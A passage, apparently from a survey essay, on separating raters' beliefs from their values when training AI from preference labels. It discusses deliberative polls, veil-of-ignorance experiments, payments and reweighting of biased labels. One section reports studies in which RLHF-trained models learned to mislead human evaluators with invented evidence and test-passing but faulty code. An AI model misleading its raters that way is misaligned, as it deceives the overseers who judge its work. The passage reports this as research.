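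Lang and Forré prove a general version of this. The feedback determines the true objective if the actual features of every possible output are a weighted sum of the feature combinations the rater perceived in the examples. This condition requires the rater to notice each important feature at least some of the time. A rater who believes every confident health claim would fail it, because nothing in that rater's labels shows how they would treat a claim they knew to be false.

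A developer also doesn't need to know the rater's exact concepts. A broader model of beliefs works if it can represent every combination of values and feedback that the true one can, and if it leaves no ambiguity of its own. Lang and Forré suggest building one from the internal states of a large AI model, where researchers have found that many human concepts correspond to simple directions. One version of the AI model would represent what actually happened, and a second would represent what the rater thinks happened. The second might be instructed to think like a typical evaluator, or it might be an earlier, less capable version with similar blind spots. The developer would learn the rater's values by fitting the rater's scores to the second version, then apply those values to the first.

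This proposal is preliminary and comes without an experiment. Its most uncertain step is getting the second version to share the rater's mistakes. An AI model can imitate a misinformed person in what it writes while its internal states still represent the claim as false. The developer would then wrongly assume the rater knew the claim was false, and might conclude that the rater likes false health claims.

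### When the trained model changes what raters believe

So far we have treated b as a fixed property of the raters. But training rewards answers that raise the score, and an answer can raise it by giving raters false beliefs. A correction based on the raters' beliefs before training may therefore be too small afterward.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested for this with small models of the time. In one task, a model answered a question about a long passage by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program. Thirty-five people with experience in reading and question-answering had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each program. Neither group knew whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF, and both earned more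 for correct judgments.

For the reading task, the researchers used two reward models, one trained on general comparisons of chatbot answers and one on judgments of similar arguments. For the programming task, they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests, because a pilot study had found that people mostly check programs with a few simple tests.

| Task | Rise in approval | Judgments that were wrong, before and after RLHF | Wrong outputs that people approved, before and after RLHF |
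|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The outputs hardly became more accurate. After RLHF, the reading model was better at inventing convincing evidence and keeping its argument consistent. The programming model wrote tangled code that passed the evaluators' own tests but failed more thorough ones. The evaluators spent slightly longer on the programs written after RLHF (558 seconds against 540), so they were not being lazy.

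In the general reading task, the log-odds of approving a wrong answer rose from −0.13 to 0.86. A developer who had measured the evaluators' errors before training and subtracted them afterward would have been off by about 1. (These were judgments of single answers, so the number doesn't transfer directly to comparisons.)

A later reanalysis casts doubt on how much of this effect RLHF would normally cause. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the reward models for the reading task were never given the passage, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it against the text. The model being trained was given only the beginning of each passage. In about 86–88% of cases, that part did not contain enough information to answer the question, so training could teach the model to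 sound right but not to find the correct answer.

Chandna and colleagues reran the reading task with the general reward model, the full passages and a newer model that could read them. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and rewards no longer rose while accuracy fell. When they kept the newer model but removed the full passages, accuracy stayed close to chance. Rewards still did not rise while accuracy fell, so the missing passages cannot be the whole explanation for the original result. They changed only this setup and did not repeat the study with human evaluators. They also found that roughly a third of the prompts in the programming task had been cut off, but did not retrain a model with the full prompts.

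They accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and dispute only whether this experiment measured how strong that incentive is in ordinary RLHF. The original result is still a warning about reward models that cannot check the facts. A reward model trained on labels from people who have not read the vitamin trials could have much the same problem.

If raters' choices change during training, it can also be unclear whether their beliefs or their values changed. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a system that shows people manipulative advertisements and infers from their purchases that they really like the products. The purchases could mean that the advertisements gave people a new want, or that the advertisements made them act against what they still want. A developer who assumes that choices always reveal values would judge the system successful even when it had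 manipulated people.

### When the seller believes because of the stake

The methods for separating beliefs from values mostly treat them as independent. Evans and colleagues start with independent probabilities for what the walker believes and what the walker likes. Lang and Forré allow a rater to have mistaken beliefs about an output, but in their model, what the rater perceives does not depend on what the rater wants. A seller who has come to believe the sales pitch because it is profitable violates this assumption.

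Consider three sellers whose labels all have log-odds of 0.85 and who would value A by 1 if they were informed and had no stake. The first made an honest mistake. The second knows the trials failed and lies. The third sincerely believes in the vitamin, but only because admitting the truth would be costly. Suppose the developer shows each of them the trial reports and also has them rate a matched product that they don't sell. In the simplest case, the log-odds would be:

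| Seller | Vitamin labels at first | Vitamin labels after reading the trials | Labels for the matched product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honestly mistaken | 0.85 | −1 | 0.85 |
| Lying | 0.85 | 0.85 | −1 |
| Believing because of the stake | 0.85 | 0.85 | −1 |

The honestly mistaken seller behaves differently from the other two, assuming that the mistake covers both products. The other two look identical, because the liar ignores the reports and the motivated believer finds reasons to dismiss them, perhaps that the doses were too low. Asking them what they believe may not help, because the liar has good reason to claim to believe in the vitamin.

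A developer who wants v doesn't need to know how the 1.85 divides between b and s. The idealized judgment removes both the false belief and the stake, so the developer can use the −1 from the matched product. But the comparison works only if the belief disappears along with the stake. A seller who has spent years defending one vitamin may have come to trust supplements in general and distrust trials. That seller would choose the false assurance for the matched product too, and the developer would take the choice for an honest mistake or a real preference for B.

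Yudkowsky suggested correcting the belief inside a computer model of the seller. But if the stake keeps the belief in place, the actual seller would never hold the corrected belief. The model would show what someone else with the seller's values would do after accepting the evidence, which may still be the right target, but it would not predict what this seller would do after reading the reports.

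Correcting the seller's belief might also change their values. Suppose the seller sees themselves as honest and helpful to customers. Accepting the trial results would mean admitting that they had sold a useless product for years. They might quit, or they might keep selling and decide that a little exaggeration is harmless, so that they now value A over B by only 0.2.

In that case v could be either −1, the value before the correction, or −0.2, the value after it. Harsanyi's definition of true preferences seems to favor the second, since it reflects what the seller wants with all the facts. But the seller may have adopted the new attitude just to avoid feeling guilty, rather than in the calm state of mind that Harsanyi also required. Measuring the labels more precisely would not settle which value the developer should use. If the target is the seller's values before the correction, the developer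 has to learn them from questions on which the seller had nothing to protect.

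## What happens when raters are informed, paid or repositioned before they judge

A developer can also change a rater's situation before the rater judges, instead of correcting the label afterward. The developer might show the seller the trial reports, pay for correct answers, or ask for a choice before anyone knows who will benefit. If the developer picks at random which raters get this treatment, the other raters show what would have happened without it. Suppose 70% of ordinary raters choose the false assurance, B, but only 55% of those who first read the trial reports do. The reports then reduced the share choosing B by 15 percentage points. False beliefs may account for more than that, since some raters will have read the reports without believing them.

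Researchers have tried most of these treatments on people, though seldom on people who compare chatbot answers.

### Rating advice after it has played out

Someone who has just talked to a shopping chatbot can only guess how the purchase will turn out, and the chatbot influences that guess. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested what happens if people rate the chatbot again once they know how the purchase turned out.

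In one experiment, 200 people recruited online each had a shopping task with a fixed requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution. Participants couldn't see the products' features and had to ask a chatbot about them. They decided whether to buy and rated the chatbot from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, everyone rated the chatbot again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product. Half the participants used a chatbot trained on immediate ratings, and the other half used one trained on ratings that took the outcome into account.

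| Chatbot trained on | First rating | Second rating | Benefit to the shopper | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Ratings after the outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

The benefit is 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying a product that lacks the required feature. For a suitable product, it is the lowest price among suitable products divided by the price paid, with a maximum of 1.

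A developer who saw only the first ratings would think the two chatbots were equally good. Learning the outcome lowered the first chatbot's rating by more than a point, although the shoppers' requirement had not changed. The new information seems to have corrected a false belief, and the shoppers reached the new verdict themselves, since nobody told them what to think of the chatbot. However, the experimenters chose the requirement, so the study provides little evidence about people who want different things. Some buyers may also have been rating the product instead of the advice, and a product can disappoint even when the advice was honest, for example if a good television arrives broken.

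The training ratings came from a language model that played the shopper and judged 10,000 pairs of conversations. The human study therefore tests the finished chatbots, not whether people's own later ratings would train a good one.

Waiting for real outcomes would be slow and sometimes dangerous, so Liang and colleagues propose showing raters a simulated outcome. Suppose the right television is worth 1 to the shopper and the wrong one −1. The chatbot has persuaded the shopper that there is a 90% chance that the television has 8K resolution, so the shopper expects

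0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8

A second model simulates the purchase without seeing the conversation. It puts the chance at 10%, which gives −0.8. The chatbot can raise the first number by lying, but not the second. Liang and colleagues point out that this holds even if the simulator is inaccurate, because its errors don't depend on what the chatbot said.

This removes a reason to mislead people but doesn't correct the simulator's errors. If the simulator wrongly predicts that vitamin customers get healthier, it will make raters more confident in B. A store's database can show what resolution a television has, but for the vitamin, the developer would need to give the simulator the trial results, and could just as easily show them to the rater.

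The method has one advantage over Lang and Forré's proposal to model what a misled rater believed. The developer doesn't need to know what mistake the rater made, only what happened next. But seeing the outcome won't change the choice of a seller who picked B for the money, because the simulation shows the seller earning a commission, even though the customer is no healthier.

### Briefing people and letting them talk

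Political scientists have tried informing people much more thoroughly, through deliberative polls. Organizers survey a random sample of the public and give the participants balanced briefing papers. The participants then discuss the issues in small moderated groups, question experts who disagree with one another, and take the survey again.

*Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) describes a poll that brought 523 American voters together for a long weekend in 2019. A control group answered the same questions without attending. Some of the changes were very large. Among Republicans, support for making undocumented immigrants return home before applying to live in the United States fell from about 79% to 40%, a shift of about 1.7 on the scale of a reward difference.

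People's views can shift a lot without converging. *Deliberative Distortions?* (2022), by Luskin, Sood and colleagues, examined 21 deliberative polls, covering 2,601 pairings of a discussion group with an issue, and found only a faint tendency for group members' views to become more alike. The idealized judgment doesn't require raters to agree, so this finding doesn't count against it.

Discussion may also make that disagreement easier to combine. List, Luskin and colleagues (2013) found that after deliberation, more people ranked options as if they lay along a single scale, mainly on issues that had received little public attention. Such rankings make circular majorities, like the one over the blunt, gentle and brief answers, less likely.

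Participants in a weekend like this learn facts, meet people whom a policy would affect, and have to defend their opinions to strangers, so nobody can say how much of the shift came from the facts. Because they have heard both sides and been able to argue back, they can fairly call the resulting verdict their own, probably more so than a rater who has read only the developer's summary. But they all went through one program, with the facts in one order, and a different program might have led them to a different verdict. Such a weekend is also far too expensive for ordinary labels, though a developer could use one for a few contested questions, such as how bluntly to deliver a prognosis.

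### Choosing before knowing who gains

The philosopher John Rawls proposed the veil of ignorance as a way for people to choose principles for their society. In *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023) applied the idea to an AI assistant.

Participants played a game in which four people harvested trees, each in their own field. Some fields had many more trees than others. Each participant chose one of two principles for an AI assistant: help the players who were worst off, or collect as many trees as possible, which meant helping those with the richest fields. A participant's bonus depended on the harvest in their own field. Some participants knew which field they had when they chose, while others found out afterward.

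| Study | People recruited | Setting | Odds ratio for helping the worst off (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 239 | Written description of the game | 9.3 (2.7 to 37.6) |
| 2 | 890 | Larger repeat of study 1 | 2.6 (1.5 to 4.5) |
| 3 | 891 | Game played in real time | 2.2 (1.2 to 4.0) |
| 4 | 253 | Participants knew the other players were bots | 4.5 (1.4 to 16.8) |
| 5 | 235 | Principles labeled only "A" and "B" | No clear effect (p = 0.21) |

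An odds ratio of 2.6 means that the odds of choosing to help the worst off were 2.6 times as high behind the veil. If half of the people who knew their field would choose to help the worst off, about 72% would do so behind the veil. The two large studies give the most reliable estimates, and the odds ratio of 9.3 is probably too high.

In study 5, participants saw bar charts of the harvests without a description of either principle. The study was small and could have missed a modest effect, but Weidinger and colleagues suspect that people need a principle in words before they reason about it morally. That would be a problem for rating, because raters usually compare two answers without seeing the principle behind either. A developer who adds a description such as "this answer protects the most disadvantaged" may strengthen the veil's effect, but also steers the rater.

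In Study 4, participants behind the veil favored the worst off, even though bots don't need trees. An impartial judge who cared about everyone's welfare would have no reason to help the unlucky bots. The participants may have been protecting themselves in case they got a poor field, or following a habit of fairness without asking who benefited.

Weidinger and colleagues compared these explanations in study 1. Participants' attitudes to risk accounted for only 6.5% of the variation in choices behind the veil, while whether they mentioned fairness when giving their reasons accounted for 51.2%. But participants gave those reasons after choosing, so some may have been justifying a choice they had made on other grounds.

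### Whether people stand by the choice

After the game, the researchers gave each participant a new field and asked which principle they would choose for another, hypothetical round. Some participants had benefited from their first choice but would now lose by repeating it. In study 2, among people in this position who had chosen to help the worst off, 66% of the veil group repeated their choice, compared with 30% of those who had known their field. Among those who had instead chosen to maximize the harvest, 29% of the veil group and 33% of the others repeated it.

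This is the best evidence here that a repositioned verdict reflects the rater's own view. But part of the difference comes from who made each choice. Someone who knew they had a poor field may have chosen to help poor fields for the bonus, and would naturally switch after getting a rich one. Nobody behind the veil could have chosen for that reason. The result therefore shows that choices behind the veil depended less on self-interest, but it doesn't show that the veil gave people a lasting commitment. The second choice also cost nothing, because the extra round was hypothetical.

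### Different veils, different answers

Huang, Greene and Bazerman (2019), in *Veil-Of-Ignorance Reasoning Favors the Greater Good*, found that the veil made people more likely to favor helping the greatest number. Participants kept all their information but imagined having an equal chance of being each person in a dilemma. They said what they would want for themselves, then judged the ordinary version of the dilemma. In one case, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pushes a sixth into its path. A person equally likely to be any of the six has a five-in-six chance of surviving if someone pushes, and a one-in-six chance otherwise. The exercise made people more likely to approve of pushing and, in a real donation decision, to choose the more effective charity.

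One check used a scenario in which a self-driving car could save nine pedestrians by killing its passenger. Both groups thought about their chances of being each person, but the control group imagined a nine-in-ten chance of being the passenger, while the other group imagined an equal chance of being anyone involved. The control group was less willing to approve of saving the pedestrians, so the effect seems to come from impartiality and not just from thinking about odds or other people's positions.

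The results don't contradict those of Weidinger and colleagues. In the trolley case, the choice that saves the most people also gives each person the best chance. In the harvesting game, the principle with the higher average can leave the worst-off player with less. Suppose one principle gives the four players 2, 4, 10 and 12 trees, and the other gives them 4, 5, 7 and 8. The first has the higher average (7 against 6), but the second has the better worst case (4 against 2). As with the tenant's letter, impartiality doesn't settle what people should be impartial about, so someone behind the veil could choose either principle, depending on whether they cared more about the average or the worst position.

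*Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)* (2026) describes an older experiment with more options, in which Frohlich and Oppenheimer had 34 groups of five students consider four rules for distributing income: raise the lowest income as far as possible, maximize the average, maximize it with a guaranteed minimum, or maximize it with a limit on inequality. The students then chose rules, and a random draw decided their income class and how much real money they received. Weidinger and colleagues, who offered only two principles, report that Frohlich and his colleagues found support for combining a minimum with a high average, and they recommend testing such combinations for AI. *NormCoRe* adapts the student experiment to groups of AI agents. This could show how AI agents settle on norms, but it can't replace asking people, because an AI agent may not choose what an impartial rater would.

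The clearest test of a private stake came during the COVID-19 pandemic, when researchers asked 1,256 Americans whether a doctor could give the last ventilator to a 25-year-old instead of a 65-year-old who had arrived slightly earlier. Among people aged 60 or over, 33% approved. The share rose to 62% among those in this age group who had first imagined an equal chance of being either patient, about the same as among younger people who had done the exercise. The older group had only 110 people, but the size of the change suggests many of them had been favoring their own age group.

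In this exercise, the vitamin seller would imagine having an equal chance of being the seller or any one of the customers. This could weaken the commission's influence without hiding anything from the seller. It would not correct a false belief, since someone who thinks the vitamin works would want it recommended whoever they turned out to be. It might reduce ill will, because a rater who could turn out to belong to the mocked group has a reason not to pick mockery. But none of these experiments tested whether it does, and someone who hates a group enough may accept the risk.

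### Paying for correct answers

In American surveys, Democrats and Republicans often give different answers to factual questions, such as whether inflation rose under a particular president. They may believe their answers, or they may just be giving the ones that favor their party. Bullock, Gerber and colleagues (2015) tested this in *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics* by randomly offering some people small payments for correct answers. The payments cut the gap between the parties by more than half. When the researchers also paid a smaller amount for "don't know", the gap shrank by about 80%.

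Someone who changes an answer for a small payment probably didn't hold the first one firmly. The further drop with "don't know" suggests that many people had no belief about the question, like the raters who Ghafouri and colleagues suspect have no view. But paid answers may also be insincere, since a person might give the answer they expect the researcher to mark as correct while privately doubting it. In a later study of partisan gaps, Peterson and Iyengar (2021) found that substantial disagreement remained even with payments, which suggests that part of the gap is sincere.

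A payment can therefore help a developer tell a seller who is lying from one who is honestly mistaken. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the developer checks one label in 20 against known facts and pays $10 if it is correct. Each correct label then earns the seller 50 cents on average. If one dishonest label among thousands would add less than that to the seller's expected sales, the seller earns more by labeling honestly. A seller who labels thousands of comparisons might still gain more by lying.

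Paying raters doesn't give them facts they lack, though. The evaluators in the study by Wen and colleagues also earned more for correct judgments, but still approved more wrong answers after the model was trained with RLHF. Paying for correct judgments also requires knowing the correct answer. The developer knows it for the vitamin trials, but not for whether to give a patient a blunt or a gentle prognosis. Paying raters to agree with the majority would only lead the minority to hide its view.

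### The price of making honesty the best strategy

Without an answer key, a developer could try to combine labels so that raters gain nothing by lying. Kleine Buening and colleagues illustrate the problem with one rater who cares only about enthusiasm and another who cares only about caution. Answer E has half a unit of each, while answer F has three-quarters of a unit of enthusiasm and no caution.

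| | First rater's benefit | Second rater's benefit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| F | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 |

If both raters are honest, E wins. Suppose the first rater pretends to dislike caution as much as they like enthusiasm. Their reported benefit from E falls to 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, so E's total falls to 0.5 and F wins. The lie raises the first rater's benefit from 0.5 to 0.75 and leaves the second with nothing.

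Preventing every such lie greatly reduces a method's benefit. The proof uses a classic voting theorem, which implies that a method that never rewards lying must either always follow one fixed rater, ignoring everyone else, or choose only between two fixed answers, even if everyone prefers a third. These restrictions lead to the limit of 1/k of the best achievable benefit.

Kleine Buening and colleagues therefore settle for a method that leaves raters little to gain by lying. It estimates how much each rater values each feature and takes the median instead of the average. Suppose five raters value a feature at 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 1. If the last rater exaggerates to 100, the average jumps from 0.32 to about 20, but the median remains 0.2. The method also allows for uncertainty by judging each possible chatbot by its worst plausible score.

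The guarantee needs an extra assumption, roughly that the developer can adjust each feature of the chatbot's answers separately. It also needs a lot of data. With d features and n comparisons per rater, the most a rater can gain by lying shrinks in proportion to √(d/n), so four times as many comparisons halve it. The limit on how far the chatbot falls short of the best one has two main parts, proportional to

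√(d/k) and k × √(d/n)

More raters reduce the first part but increase the second. To keep the second part from growing when the number of raters doubles, each rater has to make four times as many comparisons, which means eight times as many labels in all. This is a worst-case limit, and the method may need less data in practice. The paper proves theorems and doesn't test the method on people.

Even if the method works perfectly, it only gets raters to report what they want. A seller who wants to earn a commission sincerely prefers B, and if 70 of 100 raters are such sellers, the median rater is one of them. The method removes strategic exaggeration, but reaching the idealized judgment also requires removing the raters' stake in the outcome.

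### Reminders and training

Reminding raters of their own bias is much cheaper. Hube, Fetahu and Gadiraju (2019), in *Understanding and Mitigating Worker Biases in the Crowdsourced Collection of Subjective Judgments*, asked crowd workers to decide whether statements about controversial topics were neutral or opinionated. Workers with strong opinions on a topic tended to give biased labels, and even experienced workers failed to put their views aside. Prompts that made workers aware of their bias could reduce it. Reminders are worth trying, but they can only help raters who accept that their opinion might be a bias.

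Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, went further and taught people a rule for comparing options. All participants first learned how a delivery vehicle scored points on a grid. It lost one point for each move, gained one for a coin, and gained 50 for reaching the goal. Participants then watched short stretches of the vehicle's route and said which of two they preferred.

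One rule was to count the points earned during the stretch, and the other was to judge how far the driving fell short of the best possible driving. Suppose the vehicle starts ten moves from the goal, so driving straight there earns 50 − 10 = 40 points. In one stretch, it spends three moves going the wrong way and collects two coins, for a score of −1. It is now 13 moves from the goal and can earn 37 more points, for a total of 36. In the other stretch, it makes three moves toward the goal, for a score of −3, and can still finish with a total of 40. The first stretch earns more points even though its driving is worse.

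The experiments tried several ways of moving people toward one rule or the other:

| Treatment | People per group | Effect on people's choices |
|---|---|---|
| Showing each stretch's score under the rule | 39 or 43, with 42 controls | Clear shift toward either rule |
| Training people to use the rule | 10, with 10 controls | Clear shift toward either rule |
| Training in one game, then rating another | 10, with 10 controls | Clear shift only for counting points |
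| Changing the question | 9, with 9 controls | Small but clear shift for counting points, none established for judging the driving |

The rewording replaced "Which path do you prefer?" with a question about immediate outcomes or about better decision-making. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that training failed to carry over for the driving rule because calculating it tired people out. There was also less room for improvement, since untrained people already tended to judge the quality of the driving. The groups were small and compared routes, not chatbot answers.

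Having raters follow a rule more closely did not always help the developer. After the researchers trained people to count points, the reward functions learned from those people's labels performed comparatively poorly. The researchers attribute this to an identification problem with that rule.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say that they changed how people expressed their values without changing the values. That is plausible in their game, where the researchers had supplied the values and could check them. The claim is harder to defend when a developer trains raters to prefer gentle prognoses. The same kind of training moved people toward either of two rules, so raters who follow a rule after training might not have reached it by themselves. A developer could check whether the trainer determined the verdict by training a second group in the opposite direction and seeing whether each group's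 labels follow its training.

Some training only clarifies the question. A rater who learns to ask "Which answer is accurate?" instead of "Which do I like?" still has to judge whether the vitamin works. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also cite research in which people changed their labels when they knew they were training an AI system, sometimes overriding their own judgment to teach it norms they thought it should have. This gives some support to Goodin's idea that people judge differently in a public role, though some people may see hostility as a public duty.

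### Tired and distressed raters

Harsanyi wanted people to judge in a calm state of mind, and a rater's working conditions can prevent that. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose that stressed or distressed raters may favor answers that validate the user's feelings immediately and unconditionally, and that wait longer before suggesting practical help. A chatbot trained on those ratings would comfort people in crisis at length but be slower to point them to help.

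They describe two ways this could happen. Raters might label violent or abusive material for a safety project and still be distressed when they move on to comparing answers, in which case their labels should depend on their previous assignments. Or the comparisons themselves might include conversations about suicide or abuse, and then labels should drift within a session as distressing prompts accumulate.

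This is still a hypothesis, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk have not measured any change in ratings. The evidence of psychological strain comes mostly from content moderation and safety labeling, and there is little public evidence about people who compare chatbot answers.

The proposed pilot study would give 200 prompts, divided equally among trauma, loneliness, neutral questions and borderline safety cases, to three versions of one open model from successive stages of training. Each version would answer every prompt five times, for a total of 3,000 answers. Software would measure features such as how early an answer validates the user's feelings and how much it redirects the user toward help. The researchers would keep only the measures that proved reliable, then check whether the features appear together and whether they appear mostly in answers to distressing prompts.

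Even a positive result would show only that the measures can detect this style. The style could have come from GPT-4o instead of tired people, because that OpenAI model supplied preference ratings for one stage of the open model's training. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk say that testing the cause would require records from individual raters or a controlled experiment, such as one comparing ratings made under neutral and stressful conditions. They note that such an experiment would need ethical review because it could retraumatize people.

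Better working conditions are worth having for the raters' own sake, and a rested rater is less likely to misread a trial report. But rest does not remove the bias that comes from earning a commission or from long-held contempt. Distress also doesn't always make a rater's judgment worse. A rater who has just read a dozen messages from people in crisis may be overwhelmed, or may understand better than a rested colleague what those people need to hear. An experiment could show that the two raters choose differently, but the developer would need other evidence to decide whose label is closer to the idealized judgment.

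## Adjusting labels after collection and training on an estimated ideal judgment

Briefing every rater, or finding raters with no stake for every comparison, would cost too much, so a developer will usually have many ordinary labels and only a few careful ones. The developer will want to use both to estimate what the raters would have chosen if they had been informed and impartial. Political scientists have made similar estimates for voters since at least the 1990s.

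### Simulating informed voters

Political scientists use the term enlightened preferences for the opinions people would hold if they knew as much as the best-informed people of similar background. In *Uninformed votes* (1996), Larry Bartels estimated them for American presidential elections from 1972 to 1992. Scott Althaus and others later applied the idea to opinion polls.

The estimate starts with a regression, a formula fitted to survey data that links people's choices to their political knowledge and background. The formula can let the effect of knowledge vary by group, since information might move rich and poor voters in opposite directions. The researcher then raises every respondent's knowledge score to the maximum, leaves their background unchanged, and calculates how each person would probably have voted.

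A developer could do the same with raters who have taken a short quiz on the vitamin trials. Suppose the fitted formula is

log-odds of choosing B = 1 − 2.4K + 0.5S − 0.3KS

K is the quiz score, from 0 to 1, and S is 1 for people who take supplements and 0 for everyone else. A supplement taker who scored 0.2 has log-odds of 0.96, or a 72% chance, of choosing B, the false assurance. Setting K to 1 lowers that chance to 23%. For someone who takes no supplements, it lowers the chance from 63% to 20%. If half the raters take supplements and every rater scored 0.2, B's estimated share drops from 68% to 21%.

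Bartels reports in *The Irrational Electorate* that people's actual votes fell about halfway between what they would have chosen if fully informed and what they would have chosen by tossing a coin. Many of these errors canceled out, but the popular vote still differed from the informed result by an average of three percentage points, and incumbents generally did better than they would have with informed voters. A three-point lean in the labels would matter to a developer, because RLHF can greatly amplify small leans.

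Later simulations differ on how much information matters. One of six Canadian elections and two of six Swedish ones would probably have ended differently if voters had been informed. But researchers who also modeled turnout found that knowledge mainly strengthened people's existing leanings, and that the few changed votes largely canceled each other out.

The main objection is that knowledgeable people differ from others in ways the survey did not measure. Suppose 70% of raters who don't know the trials choose B, and 20% of those who do. The regression attributes the whole gap to knowledge. But the raters who know the trials may be skeptical people, 40% of whom would have chosen B before reading anything. Reading then lowered their share by 20 points. If it would do the same for the other raters, their informed share is 50%, not 20%. This is a serious problem in the political research, where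 techniques meant to reduce it often shrank the estimated effect of information to between a half and a quarter of its former size.

General knowledge also poorly predicts whether someone has a particular fact right. In a 1988 survey, most strong Democrats said inflation had worsened under President Reagan, although it had fallen from 13.5% to 4.1%. Bartels notes that such errors are often most common among people otherwise well informed about politics. A developer should therefore quiz raters on the vitamin trials rather than on science in general.

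The simulation makes people informed but does not change their interests. A developer could add a variable for whether the rater sells supplements and set that to zero as well. The same objection applies, because people may have started selling supplements after coming to trust them, and setting the variable to zero would remove the effect of that trust along with the effect of the commission.

### Discard, reweight or replace

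A developer who suspects particular labels can discard them, give them less weight, or replace them with an estimate of the right verdict. Suppose 80 of 100 raters would favor the accurate answer, A, if they were impartial, and bias flips 30% of those 80 verdicts to B. The dataset then has 56 labels for A and 44 for B. If the developer somehow knows which 24 labels flipped, the treatments give different results:

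| Treatment of the 24 flipped labels | Share for A | Reward difference in favor of A |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them | 56% | 0.24 |
| Count each as half | 64% | 0.56 |
| Discard them | 74% | 1.03 |
| Replace them with A | 80% | 1.39 |

Even discarding exactly the 24 flipped labels leaves A's share too low, because those raters would have picked A and are no longer counted. Replacing the labels recovers the right share, but it is also the riskiest method when the developer is wrong, since it turns a sincere vote for B into a vote for A. If the developer can't tell the 24 flipped labels from the 20 sincere ones and treats all 44 as suspect, discarding and replacing both give A 100%. Counting the suspect labels at half weight gives A 72%, which is much closer to the true share.

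The developer can also correct the total without knowing which labels flipped. If bias flips a fraction f of the impartial verdicts for A, and flips none the other way, then

impartial share for A = observed share for A / (1 − f)

With an assumed flip rate of f = 0.3, this gives 0.56 / 0.7 = 80%. Assuming 10% gives 62%, and assuming 44% gives 100%. Every rate in that range fits the labels perfectly, so the developer faces the identification problem and has to estimate f from something other than the labels.

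One way to estimate the flip rate is to have informed raters with no stake rejudge a sample of comparisons. Suppose they favor the accurate answer in 200 comparisons, and the original label went the other way in 60 of those. The estimated flip rate is 30%, but with a sample of that size it could plausibly be anywhere from about 24% to 36%. The corrected share for A then ranges from 73% to 88%, and the reward difference from about 1.0 to 2.0. The calculation also assumes that bias flips vitamin verdicts as often as it flips the others in the sample.

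### Using an AI model to flag biased choices

Horter and colleagues reweight labels one at a time. An AI model reads each comparison and estimates the probability D that the rater's choice reflects a cognitive bias. The rationality parameter, which standard RLHF keeps fixed, then becomes

β = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(θ − D)))

where θ sets how much suspicion it takes to lower the weight and k sets how sharply the weight falls. With θ = 0.5 and k = 10 (illustrative values), a choice with D = 0.2 gets a weight of about 0.95, and one with D = 0.8 gets about 0.05.

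Unlike a single fixed parameter, these weights can reverse a majority. Suppose three raters choose a biased answer for every one who chooses the sound answer. With the weights above, the three biased labels have a combined weight of 0.15 and the one sound label has a weight of 0.95, so the weighted total favors the sound answer.

Horter and colleagues tested this on questions that psychologists use to elicit errors. In a famous example, people read about Linda, a former student activist, and tend to think she is more likely to be a bank teller and a feminist than to be a bank teller, though a combination can't be more likely than one of its parts. The researchers used no raters and generated the labels themselves, marking the biased answer as preferred three times out of four. On a large set of questions covering 29 biases, the model trained with variable weights chose the correct answer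 67.6% of the time, compared with 42.4% before training and about 1.7% after training with fixed weights.

The gains depended almost entirely on whether the AI judge could identify the bias. For the 21 biases it identified with more than 85% accuracy, results improved by over 80 percentage points compared with fixed weights. For the four where its accuracy was close to chance, they improved by at most one percentage point. The method also needed some correct answers in advance, which the researchers used to choose k and θ. They also used 20 examples of each bias to find cases where the judge's answers were reversed.

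They acknowledge a risk of paternalism, and answer that they reinterpret choices only where long-running experiments show that people reason badly. That defense covers the vitamin example if a rater has misread the statistics, but not the patient's prognosis, since no experiment has shown that preferring a blunt answer is an error. The judge also scores only the choice, so it would treat a seller's vote for B the same as an honest mistake. That may be enough for reweighting, since both votes favor a false claim.

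### A few careful labels and many biased ones

*ABC-Align* (Frankel, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) combines a small set of trusted labels from people with a large set of biased labels from a machine, using the human labels to correct the machine ones. A developer could apply the same method with ordinary human ratings as the biased set and the verdicts of briefed, disinterested raters as the trusted set.

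The basic correction measures how far ordinary raters differ from careful raters in a random sample, then subtracts that difference from the ordinary raters' result on the full set. Suppose ordinary raters pick the overconfident answer in 68% of 10,000 comparisons about supplements. In a random sample of 200 of these, ordinary raters pick it 70% of the time and careful raters 25%. The difference is 45 points, so the corrected rate for the full set is 68 − 45 = 23%. The sample must be random because ordinary raters' error on one topic, such as vitamins, does not show how large their error is on another, such as ethnic jokes.

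With few careful labels, though, the estimated correction is itself noisy, and applying all of it can do more harm than good. Frankel and colleagues instead apply a fraction a of the correction. With a very large biased set, the best fraction is

a = B² / (B² + S/n)

where B is the size of the bias, n is the number of careful labels, and S is the variation in a careful label that the ordinary ones can't predict. If B is 0.1 and S is 0.25, the best fraction is 50% with 25 careful labels and 94% with 400. The developer accepts some remaining bias in return for a steadier estimate. Frankel and colleagues calculate this repeatedly during training, using the changes each batch of labels would make to the model instead of simple shares.

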